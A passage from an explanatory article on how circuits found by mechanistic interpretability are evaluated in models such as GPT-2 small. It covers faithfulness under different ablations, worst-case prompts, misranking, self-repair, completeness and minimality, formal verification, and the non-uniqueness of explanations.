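| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC with 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring, ACDC with 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
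| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The ablation method affects how the circuits rank as well as their scores. On the docstring task, the score of the circuit found by hand is much closer to 1 than that of the larger ACDC circuit under mean ablation, but much further from 1 under resampling. The table does not show which search method is best, because the circuits differ in size, but a researcher could make either circuit look better by reporting only one ablation method.

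### What the average hides

Even with a fixed test, a circuit can match the model on average but differ from it on most sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the IOI circuit's scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. The calculation divides by the full model's logit difference, so scores can become this large when that difference is close to zero. An average near 100% may therefore combine sentences far above 100% with others below zero. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average.

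A more direct approach is to look for the prompts on which a circuit fails worst. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for the IOI, docstring and Greater-Than circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactual ones, which gave a million pairs. They ran the circuit on every pair, replacing the signals outside it with those from the counterfactual prompt, and calculated the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's. If the model is certain of one word, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that word a probability of less than 1% (e^−5 ≈ 0.007).

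| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

They also worked out how many samples such a test needs. With 1,282 independent pairs, for example, the sample's 96th percentile is above the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. Their million pairs reuse the same prompts, so they provide much less information than a million independent pairs would. No sample of this kind can put a limit on the worst case.

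The IOI circuit's worst failures often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they have not identified those parts. The dataset contains only eight objects, so others could cause similar failures. On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst prompt pairs shared one counterfactual prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word did not occur in the clean prompt.

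The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. Its largest divergences occurred when the clean prompt had a late starting year and the counterfactual year ended in 01. The difference in the number of valid endings explains them, since a year ending in 94, for example, leaves only five, while one ending in 01 allows 98.

These divergences exaggerate how badly the circuits fail on their original tasks. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mixed prompts more freely than earlier researchers had, so an IOI sentence about a shop could receive signals from one about a hospital. In the docstring example, the ablation itself introduced the word "file". KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, whereas the 87% for the IOI circuit covers only the choice between two names. The search does show, however, that some failures follow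 a pattern that an average hides.

The model's mistakes are another such pattern. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in fewer than 1% of IOI sentences. Zhang and colleagues checked whether circuits pick the wrong name in the same sentences. Under mean ablation, the four IOI circuits in the earlier table agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the sentences it got right but only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The circuit found by hand reproduced only 15.2% of the errors, but because errors are rare, it would still agree with the model on nearly 99% of all sentences.

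One objection is that models tend to make mistakes when the leading answers are nearly tied, so even a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close to a tie. For a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that answers multiple-choice science questions, this reduced agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors, so near-ties explain that gap. On IOI, however, a gap remained for every circuit. When they restored omitted heads to the hand-found circuit at 63 combinations of head and position, it reproduced 75.1% of the errors in new sentences, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Many of the errors that the original circuit failed to reproduce evidently came from parts it had left out.

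### Whether the better circuit gets the higher score

A score that varies with the test could still help us choose between circuits, as long as the better circuit usually scored higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group as the study of model errors, tested whether it did. The paper compared circuits of exactly equal size, so that neither could score higher just by keeping more of the network.

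The researchers used 14 tasks. Four involve pretrained language models and published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings, and completing the letters of an acronym. The other ten come from InterpBench, whose networks have built-in circuits. InterpBench specifies its circuits as sets of nodes, which the researchers had to convert into edges. In one network, the listed graph had 30 edges, but reproducing everything the node-level circuit computed required 587 edges.

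Each circuit received two scores, calculated on separate sets of 100 prompts. The faithfulness score F is the average KL divergence between the model and the circuit with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The researchers calculated it under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. The behavioural score Q is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, they counted any valid year as correct. They always measured Q under resampling, with signals from three other prompts for each test prompt. Faithfulness misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W if

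Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

They first made circuits without any search, by removing anywhere from one part to 75% of the parts of a reference circuit and adding the same number from outside it. Under resampling, pairs of these edited circuits were misranked on all 14 tasks, at rates of 4.4–7.8% on the tasks with pretrained models and 0.7–16.3% on InterpBench. The errors therefore do not depend on how a search algorithm produces its circuits.

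They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a version of subnetwork probing that learns masks for edges, each 30 times per task on different prompts, and cut every resulting circuit to the size of the reference circuit. The table gives the share of pairs of circuits from the same method that were misranked on the four tasks with pretrained models. The last two columns give the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the worse circuit in a misranked pair.

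| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Loss, resampling | Loss, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Subnetwork probing (edges) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 | 11.75 |

Choosing at random would misrank at most about half of the pairs, so resampling does much better than chance and zero ablation often does not. Zero ablation is usually the worst of the three kinds of ablation, though mean ablation is worse for EAP-IG. Changing the metric does not solve the problem. Under resampling, across all four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4%, and a probability-based measure 17.6%.

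The misranking rates are weak evidence of which search method is best. EAP-IG has the highest rate under resampling, but its circuits were also among the best. On IOI, they agreed with the model on an average of 98.07% of answers, compared with 99.00% for the reference circuit. Circuits that are almost equally good are hard to rank. Agreement varied much more among the edited circuits, falling to an average of 47.73% on IOI after the largest edits, which is probably one reason their misranking rates were lower.

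The typical loss is also small. Among misranked pairs of discovered circuits under resampling, the median loss on the pretrained-model tasks was 0.67 percentage points. On IOI, where each circuit gives 300 answers (one for each combination of test prompt and replacement prompt), that is a difference of two answers. Another set of 100 prompts could reverse many differences of this size. Only 36 of the 959 misrankings led to a loss of 5 points or more, compared with 506 of 2,192 under zero ablation.

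Some misrankings also occur because F and Q measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. Circuit A gives 49% and 51%, and circuit B gives 90% and 10%. A's divergence from the model is about 0.001, and B's is about 0.49, so A has the better F. But only B gives the same answer as the model, so B has the better Q. Geng and colleagues would count this as a misranking if the pattern held across the dataset, although A arguably describes the model better, since the model gives the two names almost equal probabilities.

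### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues offer a further explanation, which they call context distortion. Ablation leaves the circuit's components intact but changes some of their inputs, so the components compute under conditions that don't occur in the normal model.

For example, suppose a neuron in the circuit outputs max(0, z + c − 4), where z comes from inside the circuit and c from outside it. On the apple sentence z is 3, and c is always 2 in normal text, so the neuron outputs 1. Zero ablation sets c to 0, so the neuron outputs 0, although c contains no information about Mary or John. A circuit that includes this neuron scores badly, and one that relies on a less important route may score higher. Replacing c with its average would keep it at 2. Resampling would too, unless c varied with some other detail of the prompt, such as the place.

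To test the explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits, 50 under resampling and 25 under each of the other two ablations. They grouped the connections outside the circuits by the component that receives them, then restored the full model's original signals on random selections of 80%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, with ten attempts at each level. A repair counted only if the same selection put the two circuits in the right order on both sets of prompts.

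They found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 misranked under resampling. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the signals into a single component. So a small part of the surrounding network can determine which of two circuits scores higher.

The repairs are weaker evidence about why misranking happens in general. The researchers chose pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in Q by at least 0.5 points (3.36 on average), which makes them clearer cases than most. They also searched for the repairs, making up to 50 attempts per pair. Requiring each repair to work on a second set of prompts guards against luck on the first, but they ran no matched random controls, so we don't know how often an equally large change with unrelated signals would also have reversed the order. The restored signals may also contain information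 about the answer that the circuit could not have computed itself. For this reason, Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnostic rather than a better way to score circuits.

The yardstick, Q, also uses resampling, so it is open to the same distortion. The high misranking rates under zero ablation partly measure how much zero ablation disagrees with resampling, and someone who trusted zero ablation more could blame resampling for the disagreement. Q has some independent support, since the built-in InterpBench circuits scored between 97.33% and 100%, and Q generally fell as the researchers replaced more of a reference circuit. The study shows that faithfulness can select a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well. It does not establish which circuit is closer to the model's mechanism, because a circuit can give the same answers as the model without working the same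 way.

### What defenders of ablation can answer

Someone who relies on ablation can reply that faithfulness was never precise enough to separate nearly equal circuits, but that it works well for larger differences. The very low scores of Punzo and colleagues' random circuits support this, and the data from Geng and colleagues partly support it. When Geng and colleagues replaced half of a published circuit, resampling misranked the edited version and the original in none of 120 comparisons across the four pretrained-model tasks. But even on this easier test, zero ablation misranked them in 26 of 30 comparisons on Greater-Than.

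Another reply is that any test of a circuit must either change the signals from the rest of the network or leave them intact. Leaving them intact avoids distorting the circuit's context, but then the rest of the model may be producing the answer. Nobody has yet found a way to isolate a circuit without changing the conditions in which it works. This justifies continuing to use ablation, but not treating one score from one kind of ablation as proof that the circuit is right.

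A useful report states the replacement signal, the prompts it came from, the metric and the order of averaging, and includes tests of any connections it claims. Seth and colleagues' CircuitKIT goes further by reporting several complementary checks instead of a single score. The evidence from individual prompts is a reason to publish the spread of scores and the worst cases too, and to measure agreement separately on the model's correct answers and its errors. When the scores of two circuits of the same size differ by only a point or two, researchers should treat the circuits as tied unless the difference recurs on new prompts and under another ablation.

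## Whether parts are missing or superfluous

Besides faithfulness, Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit for completeness (it includes everything the model uses) and minimality (it includes nothing irrelevant). Both tests involve ablating parts of the circuit itself.

### Completeness and redundant parts

Wang and colleagues call a circuit C complete if it and the full model G respond alike whichever of the circuit's components we ablate. For every set K of components in C, the incompleteness score

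|m(C∖K) − m(G∖K)|

should be small. Here C∖K is the circuit without K, with everything outside the circuit ablated as usual, and G∖K is the full model with only K ablated. If K is empty, the score compares the circuit with the intact model, so completeness includes faithfulness.

The other sets K matter when components are redundant. Suppose the output is a OR b, and both components are on for every prompt. Let m be 1 when the output is on and 0 when it is off. A greedy search such as ACDC drops whichever component it tests first, say a, and keeps b.

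| Ablated set K | m of the circuit {b} | m of the full model | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit {b} is perfectly faithful yet incomplete, because ablating b turns off the circuit's output but not the model's. The circuit {a, b} is complete, because it matches the model whichever components we ablate.

For minimality, Wang and colleagues require that every component v matters in at least some situation. There must be a set K, not containing v, for which

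|m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)|

is large. In the circuit {a, b}, ablating a alone changes nothing. Once b is gone, however, ablating a lowers m from 1 to 0, so a counts as necessary, and so does b. By these definitions {a, b} is both complete and minimal.

Many later researchers use a simpler rule, under which a component is superfluous if the circuit stays faithful without it. Under that rule, {b} is minimal but {a, b} is not, so no circuit in this example is both complete and minimal. Calling a circuit minimal is therefore ambiguous without saying which rule was used.

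### The IOI circuit under these tests

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, each whole group of heads, and ten sets that they built up one component at a time to make the incompleteness score as large as possible. The random sets and the groups gave small scores, but the built-up sets gave scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's m. Most of the built-up sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them. Since the definition covers every K, the circuit is not complete.

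Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which omits the backup and negative name movers and a few others. Its m was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it is more faithful. But it is less complete, because ablating the random sets and groups of heads harmed it much more than it harmed the full model. Under the hardest ablations, the two circuits did about equally badly.

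To test minimality, Wang and colleagues found a set K for each head such that ablating the head changed m by at least 1% of the full model's value. They chose K to suit each head, and 1% is a low threshold, so this shows that every head has some effect but not that each one is important.

### Self-repair

When a component is ablated, the rest of the network sometimes compensates for it, as the backup name movers do for the name movers. This is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it was caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

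In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then measured every layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the most likely token, excluding its influence on later layers.

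When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the favoured token, lowered it less. After ablations of middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout may still contribute to the backups in GPT-2 small, but self-repair does not require it.

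McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish two reasons why an ablation might have no effect. In the first case, one component adds x to the logit and a later component subtracts whatever the earlier one added, so the total is zero with or without the ablation. In the second case, the later component adds x only if the earlier one hasn't, so the total is x with or without the ablation. The ablated component contributed nothing overall in the first case and produced the whole result in the second. The total effect of the ablation is zero in both, so researchers also have to measure how the later components change.

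Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary training text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

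Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of models of several families and sizes. The repair rarely restored the whole effect of the ablated head, and for the same head it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. They consider it extremely difficult to summarise the amount of repair in one number.

Some of the repair does not come from any head or neuron. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head whose output points in the same direction as the rest makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′ and the remaining contributions grow. If no other component reacts,

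Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

For example, suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so rescaling by 2% offsets more than half of the loss. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. This part of self-repair is a side effect of the ablation and does not mean that the model has a backup.

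Neurons account for some of the rest. In one test on Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer often offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect. Many such neurons normally work against the head's prediction and do so less once the head is removed. Different neurons do the repair on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a list of repairers from one prompt may be of little use on another.

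Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, which each layer adjusts to improve it. The first head able to copy the name would do so, and if that head were missing, a later head would copy the name because no earlier head had. In support of this, the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text, and they start copying when they receive the input that normally goes to the name movers. However, induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have such replacements.

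Rushing and Nanda argue that imperfect repair does limited damage to circuit analysis. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when ablation understates their effects. Borderline components, though, are more likely to fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Repair can also be nearly complete on narrow datasets, where researchers find most circuits. On IOI, for example, ablating the name movers lowered m by only 5%.

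Whether backups belong in a circuit depends on what the circuit is for. They contribute little while the name movers are intact, so a description of the model's usual computation can leave them out. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour has to include them. Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness also requires them, because it covers what the model does after the name movers are removed.

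In many newer models, layers partly cancel each other's contributions even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. For independent random vectors of the same dimension, the similarity would rarely differ from zero by more than 0.03. In further experiments, the next layer corrected more strongly when the previous layer had contributed more. Ablating a layer in these models may therefore also remove part of the next layer's correction, as in the first case of the toy model. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so results from GPT-2 small may be a poor guide to how later layers in newer models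 respond to ablation.

### Searching for AND and OR

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues try to find redundant parts by running each search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They distinguish three ways a component can combine its inputs. An AND component needs all of its inputs, an OR component needs only one, and in an ADDER component each input contributes separately.

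| Type | Noising one edge in the clean run | Denoising one edge in the counterfactual run | Which search finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | large effect | little effect | noising only |
| OR | little effect | large effect | denoising only |
| ADDER | large effect | large effect | both |

Most searches use only noising, which finds at most one edge of an OR gate. Chen and colleagues classify edges by comparing the circuit found by noising with the one found by denoising. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit count as AND, those only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as ADDER.

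They checked the labels in GPT-2 small on IOI by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one. In the circuit that ACDC found, the OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while the AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which several heads can do the same job.

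Chen and colleagues build a single circuit by adding the noising and denoising objectives. They tried this with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. The combined circuits were about as faithful as circuits of equal size found by noising alone, and removing them damaged the model more. The combined circuits also varied less between runs with different random seeds. With 1,000 edges on IOI, a pair of Edge Pruning circuits differed in about 90 fewer edges on average, and a pair of ACDC circuits in about 22 fewer. Some of the variation between runs probably comes from arbitrary choices among redundant edges.

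The greater damage is less impressive than it sounds, because the denoising objective favours circuits whose removal makes the model behave as it does on the counterfactual prompt, which is almost the same thing. Damage after removal is also a weaker test than Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness. If the output is a AND b, removing a alone breaks the behaviour, so the circuit {a} passes the damage test although it can't produce the output by itself.

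The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabelled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about equally large. They acknowledge that other combinations, such as XOR, do not fit the scheme.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three statistical tests:

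- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit should score higher than the full model about half the time. They allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score on an example should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's score. Any relation suggests that useful information survives outside the circuit.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change the score more than removing most irrelevant edges would. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those. An edge had to matter more than 90% of the random ones, and a single edge that clearly fell short was enough to fail the circuit.

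They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, fraction of x | passed | passed | passed |
| Tracr, reversed list | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | failed | passed | passed |
| Docstring | failed | failed | passed |
| IOI | failed | failed | failed |
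| Greater-Than | failed | failed | failed |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, and the induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller models. The IOI circuit's failure on minimality doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because Shi and colleagues tested edges instead of heads. They also removed each edge while the rest of the circuit was intact, so an edge with a working substitute looks unnecessary. Removing about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, or about 50% in the Greater-Than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

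The equivalence test is oddly strict because it counts only how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. If the model always scores 3.5, a circuit that always scores 3.45 fails, while one that scores 10 on half the examples and −3 on the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not show a violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss violations, so the passes are weaker evidence than the failures.

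In easier tests, they compared the four circuits from trained transformers with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits about 90% as large as the full model. For the docstring and induction circuits, the figure was 30%. So all four contain something important, even if they have missing or superfluous parts.

Removing a circuit gave more confusing results. For IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the circuit alone with counterfactual signals did more damage than ablating the whole model, but this pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it, which is another reason to be cautious about Chen and colleagues' measure of completeness.

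### Four strengths of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality, all based on the simpler rule that asks whether a circuit stays faithful when it loses components. Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. Any value XORed with itself gives 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the output is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if the XOR of its components equals x₂ for all four inputs.

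| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any component or combination of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

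The first circuit is faithful because everything except v₁ cancels. Removing v₁ leaves 0, so the circuit is quasi-minimal. Removing any other single component also breaks it, so it is locally minimal too. The full network is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because removing v₁ breaks it while removing v₆ changes nothing.

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} computes x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂. Removing only v₁ changes the output to 0, and removing only v₂ or only v₃ changes it to x₁ ⊕ x₂, so removing any single component makes the circuit unfaithful. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful on its own. A search that tests one component at a time would therefore stop at three components when one is enough.

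The circuit {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂. It is subset-minimal, because neither component alone gives x₂ and the empty circuit gives 0. But it is twice the size of {v₁}, and it computes x₁ ⊕ x₂ and cancels x₁, while v₁ just copies x₂. A subset-minimal circuit can therefore suggest an unnecessarily complicated mechanism.

### The cost of finding a minimal circuit

Quasi-minimal circuits can be found with few tests. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham introduced them in 2025 in a study of the computational complexity of circuit discovery, along with a binary search for finding them. If we add components in a fixed order, from the empty circuit to the full network, we start with an unfaithful circuit and end with a faithful one, so at some point adding one component makes the circuit faithful. The search finds such a point by repeatedly halving the range, and removing the component added there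 breaks the circuit. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small require about 15 tests.

Stronger guarantees require more tests. Finding a locally minimal circuit takes repeated passes through the remaining components until no single component can be removed. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the network's size, so a network with 32,000 edges could need on the order of a billion. Checking directly that a circuit of just 20 components is subset-minimal would mean testing about a million smaller circuits.

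Faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass then finds a subset-minimal circuit. Monotonicity fails for XOR, because {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. It can also fail for the IOI circuit. If we call a circuit faithful when its m is within 0.2 of the model's, Wang and colleagues' 13-head circuit is faithful, but the 26-head circuit that contains it is not.

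Even with monotonic faithfulness, finding the smallest circuit can be very hard. Suppose that for each prompt, any one of several components can produce the right answer alone, and that these components differ between prompts. A faithful circuit must then contain at least one of them for every prompt. Finding the smallest such circuit is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

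This result is about the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Software often solves large hitting set problems in practice, and Hadad and colleagues use it to look for smallest circuits. They first search for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. For an output of (a OR b) AND c, the smallest blocking sets are {c} and {a, b}, so the smallest faithful circuits are {a, c} and {b, c}.

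Finding only some of the blocking sets still gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. If a circuit of that size is faithful, it is certain to be a smallest one. In some of Hadad and colleagues' runs, the ordinary greedy search had already found a circuit of that size, so a simple method gave the best answer despite the problem's worst-case hardness. The smallest circuit may still be incomplete. In this example, each of the two smallest circuits omits one of the two redundant components.

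### Circuits with proofs

All these definitions depend on a test of faithfulness, and researchers normally run that test on a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use neural network verification, which can prove that a network has a property for every input in a continuous region.

For example, let a model compute z + max(0, z − 1) and a circuit compute z. At z = 0.9 they agree exactly. But if z can vary by 0.3 in either direction, it can reach 1.2, where they differ by 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the circuit would pass a test at 0.9 alone, but a verifier would reject it over the full range.

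An input-robust circuit stays within a tolerance δ of the model's output for every input in a region around some reference inputs, while the rest of the network is held at fixed replacement values. A patching-robust circuit stays within δ on the reference inputs themselves, for every set of replacement signals that the rest of the network can produce on inputs from the region. Patching robustness partly solves the problem of choosing a replacement signal, since the result no longer depends on a few sampled ones.

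Verifiers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier looks for one that makes their outputs differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the halves receive different inputs, and the model's signals replace those of the components missing from the circuit. If the verifier proves that the outputs cannot differ by more than δ, the circuit is guaranteed to be robust in the sense tested.

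A greedy search can then drop a component only if the verifier certifies the remaining circuit. Hadad and colleagues tried this on small vision networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images for guiding a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and, for the others, convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image. The table compares an ordinary search on sampled inputs with the verified search for input-robust circuits, with results averaged over 100 batches of images.

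| Dataset | Components, sampled search | Robust circuits, sampled search | Components, verified search | Time in seconds, verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

The circuits from the verified search were all robust by design, and they were only 2–26% larger than those from the sampled search. The verified search took far more computing time than the sampled search, which needed less than a second. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the standard for patching robustness, and the verified circuits were about the same size.

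Hadad and colleagues also prove that requiring both kinds of robustness can make faithfulness monotonic, provided that the region for the replacement signals includes the region for the inputs. Such a circuit already tolerates any value that an excluded component could take, so adding the component back with its real value can't break it. However, the proof also assumes that if some components' signals are taken from one input and others' from another, the network could always reach the combined state on a single input. This is a demanding assumption for a trained network, where all the signals depend on the same input.

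A verifier usually calculates bounds on the output instead of its exact range. If the bounds are too wide, it may fail to certify a robust circuit, and the search then keeps a component it could have dropped. Verification is also still too limited for the leading models, and Hadad and colleagues tested no language models. In text, a small continuous change to a token's vector usually doesn't correspond to any other word, so a proof for a region around "Mary" would provide little evidence about what happens when the name is "Alice".

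## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

Even a proof that a circuit is robust does not rule out another that is equally robust. Several recent studies have looked for alternative circuits that pass the same tests and found a great many. Researchers nonetheless speak of "the IOI circuit", and most search methods return one subgraph per behaviour.

### Identifiability and incompatible explanations

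In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if no other value would produce the same data. Suppose y = (a + b)x. However many observations of x and y we collect, we can determine only the sum a + b, not a or b separately. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted criteria. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) asks whether the criteria used in mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation.

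Two different explanations can both be true. "The model marks where a name was repeated" and "heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second John to the first" describe the same step at different levels of detail. Explanations are incompatible if they cannot both be true of the same network, for example because they assign different functions to the same neuron or predict different results for the same intervention.

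By this standard, two faithful circuits can be compatible even if they consist of different edges. For example, if the output is a OR b and both components are on, either one is enough to produce the output. The two circuits conflict only when someone claims that the model gets its answer from a and not from b.

Incompatible readings of a single circuit are also possible. This small network computes the XOR of its two inputs:

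h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To describe the neurons as logic gates, we have to decide which of their values count as "on". h₁ computes OR if it is on at 1 and above, and AND if it is on only at 2. The same goes for h₂. In one reading, h₁ is OR, h₂ is AND, and the output is "h₁ but not h₂". In another, h₁ is AND, h₂ is OR, and the output is "h₂ but not h₁". Both readings give the right output for every input, but they contradict each other about what each neuron computes.

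### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, using networks so small that a computer can list every candidate explanation. They tested two strategies. The first, "where-then-what", finds a circuit and then works out what it computes, as Wang and colleagues did for the apple sentence. The second, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for parts of the network that could implement it.

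For the first strategy, they enumerated every sufficiently sparse circuit in a network trained on XOR, a function of two inputs. They found 85 that computed it perfectly. On average, each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in 535.8 ways, which makes about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and a reading.

For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues considered just two algorithms for XOR. A mapping pairs each variable of an algorithm with some part of the network. They checked these pairs with interchange interventions, which set a variable and the matching signal to the values they take on another input, and found 159 mappings that passed perfectly. In their experiments generally, more than one algorithm could fit the same network, and the same algorithm could fit several parts of it.

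The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the network. It fell when the researchers trained a network on several functions at once, probably because more of its parts were then in use and fewer were interchangeable. In a larger network that classifies digits, they could not enumerate every circuit, but they found 3,209 valid ones in the last layers alone.

### How much the XOR result proves

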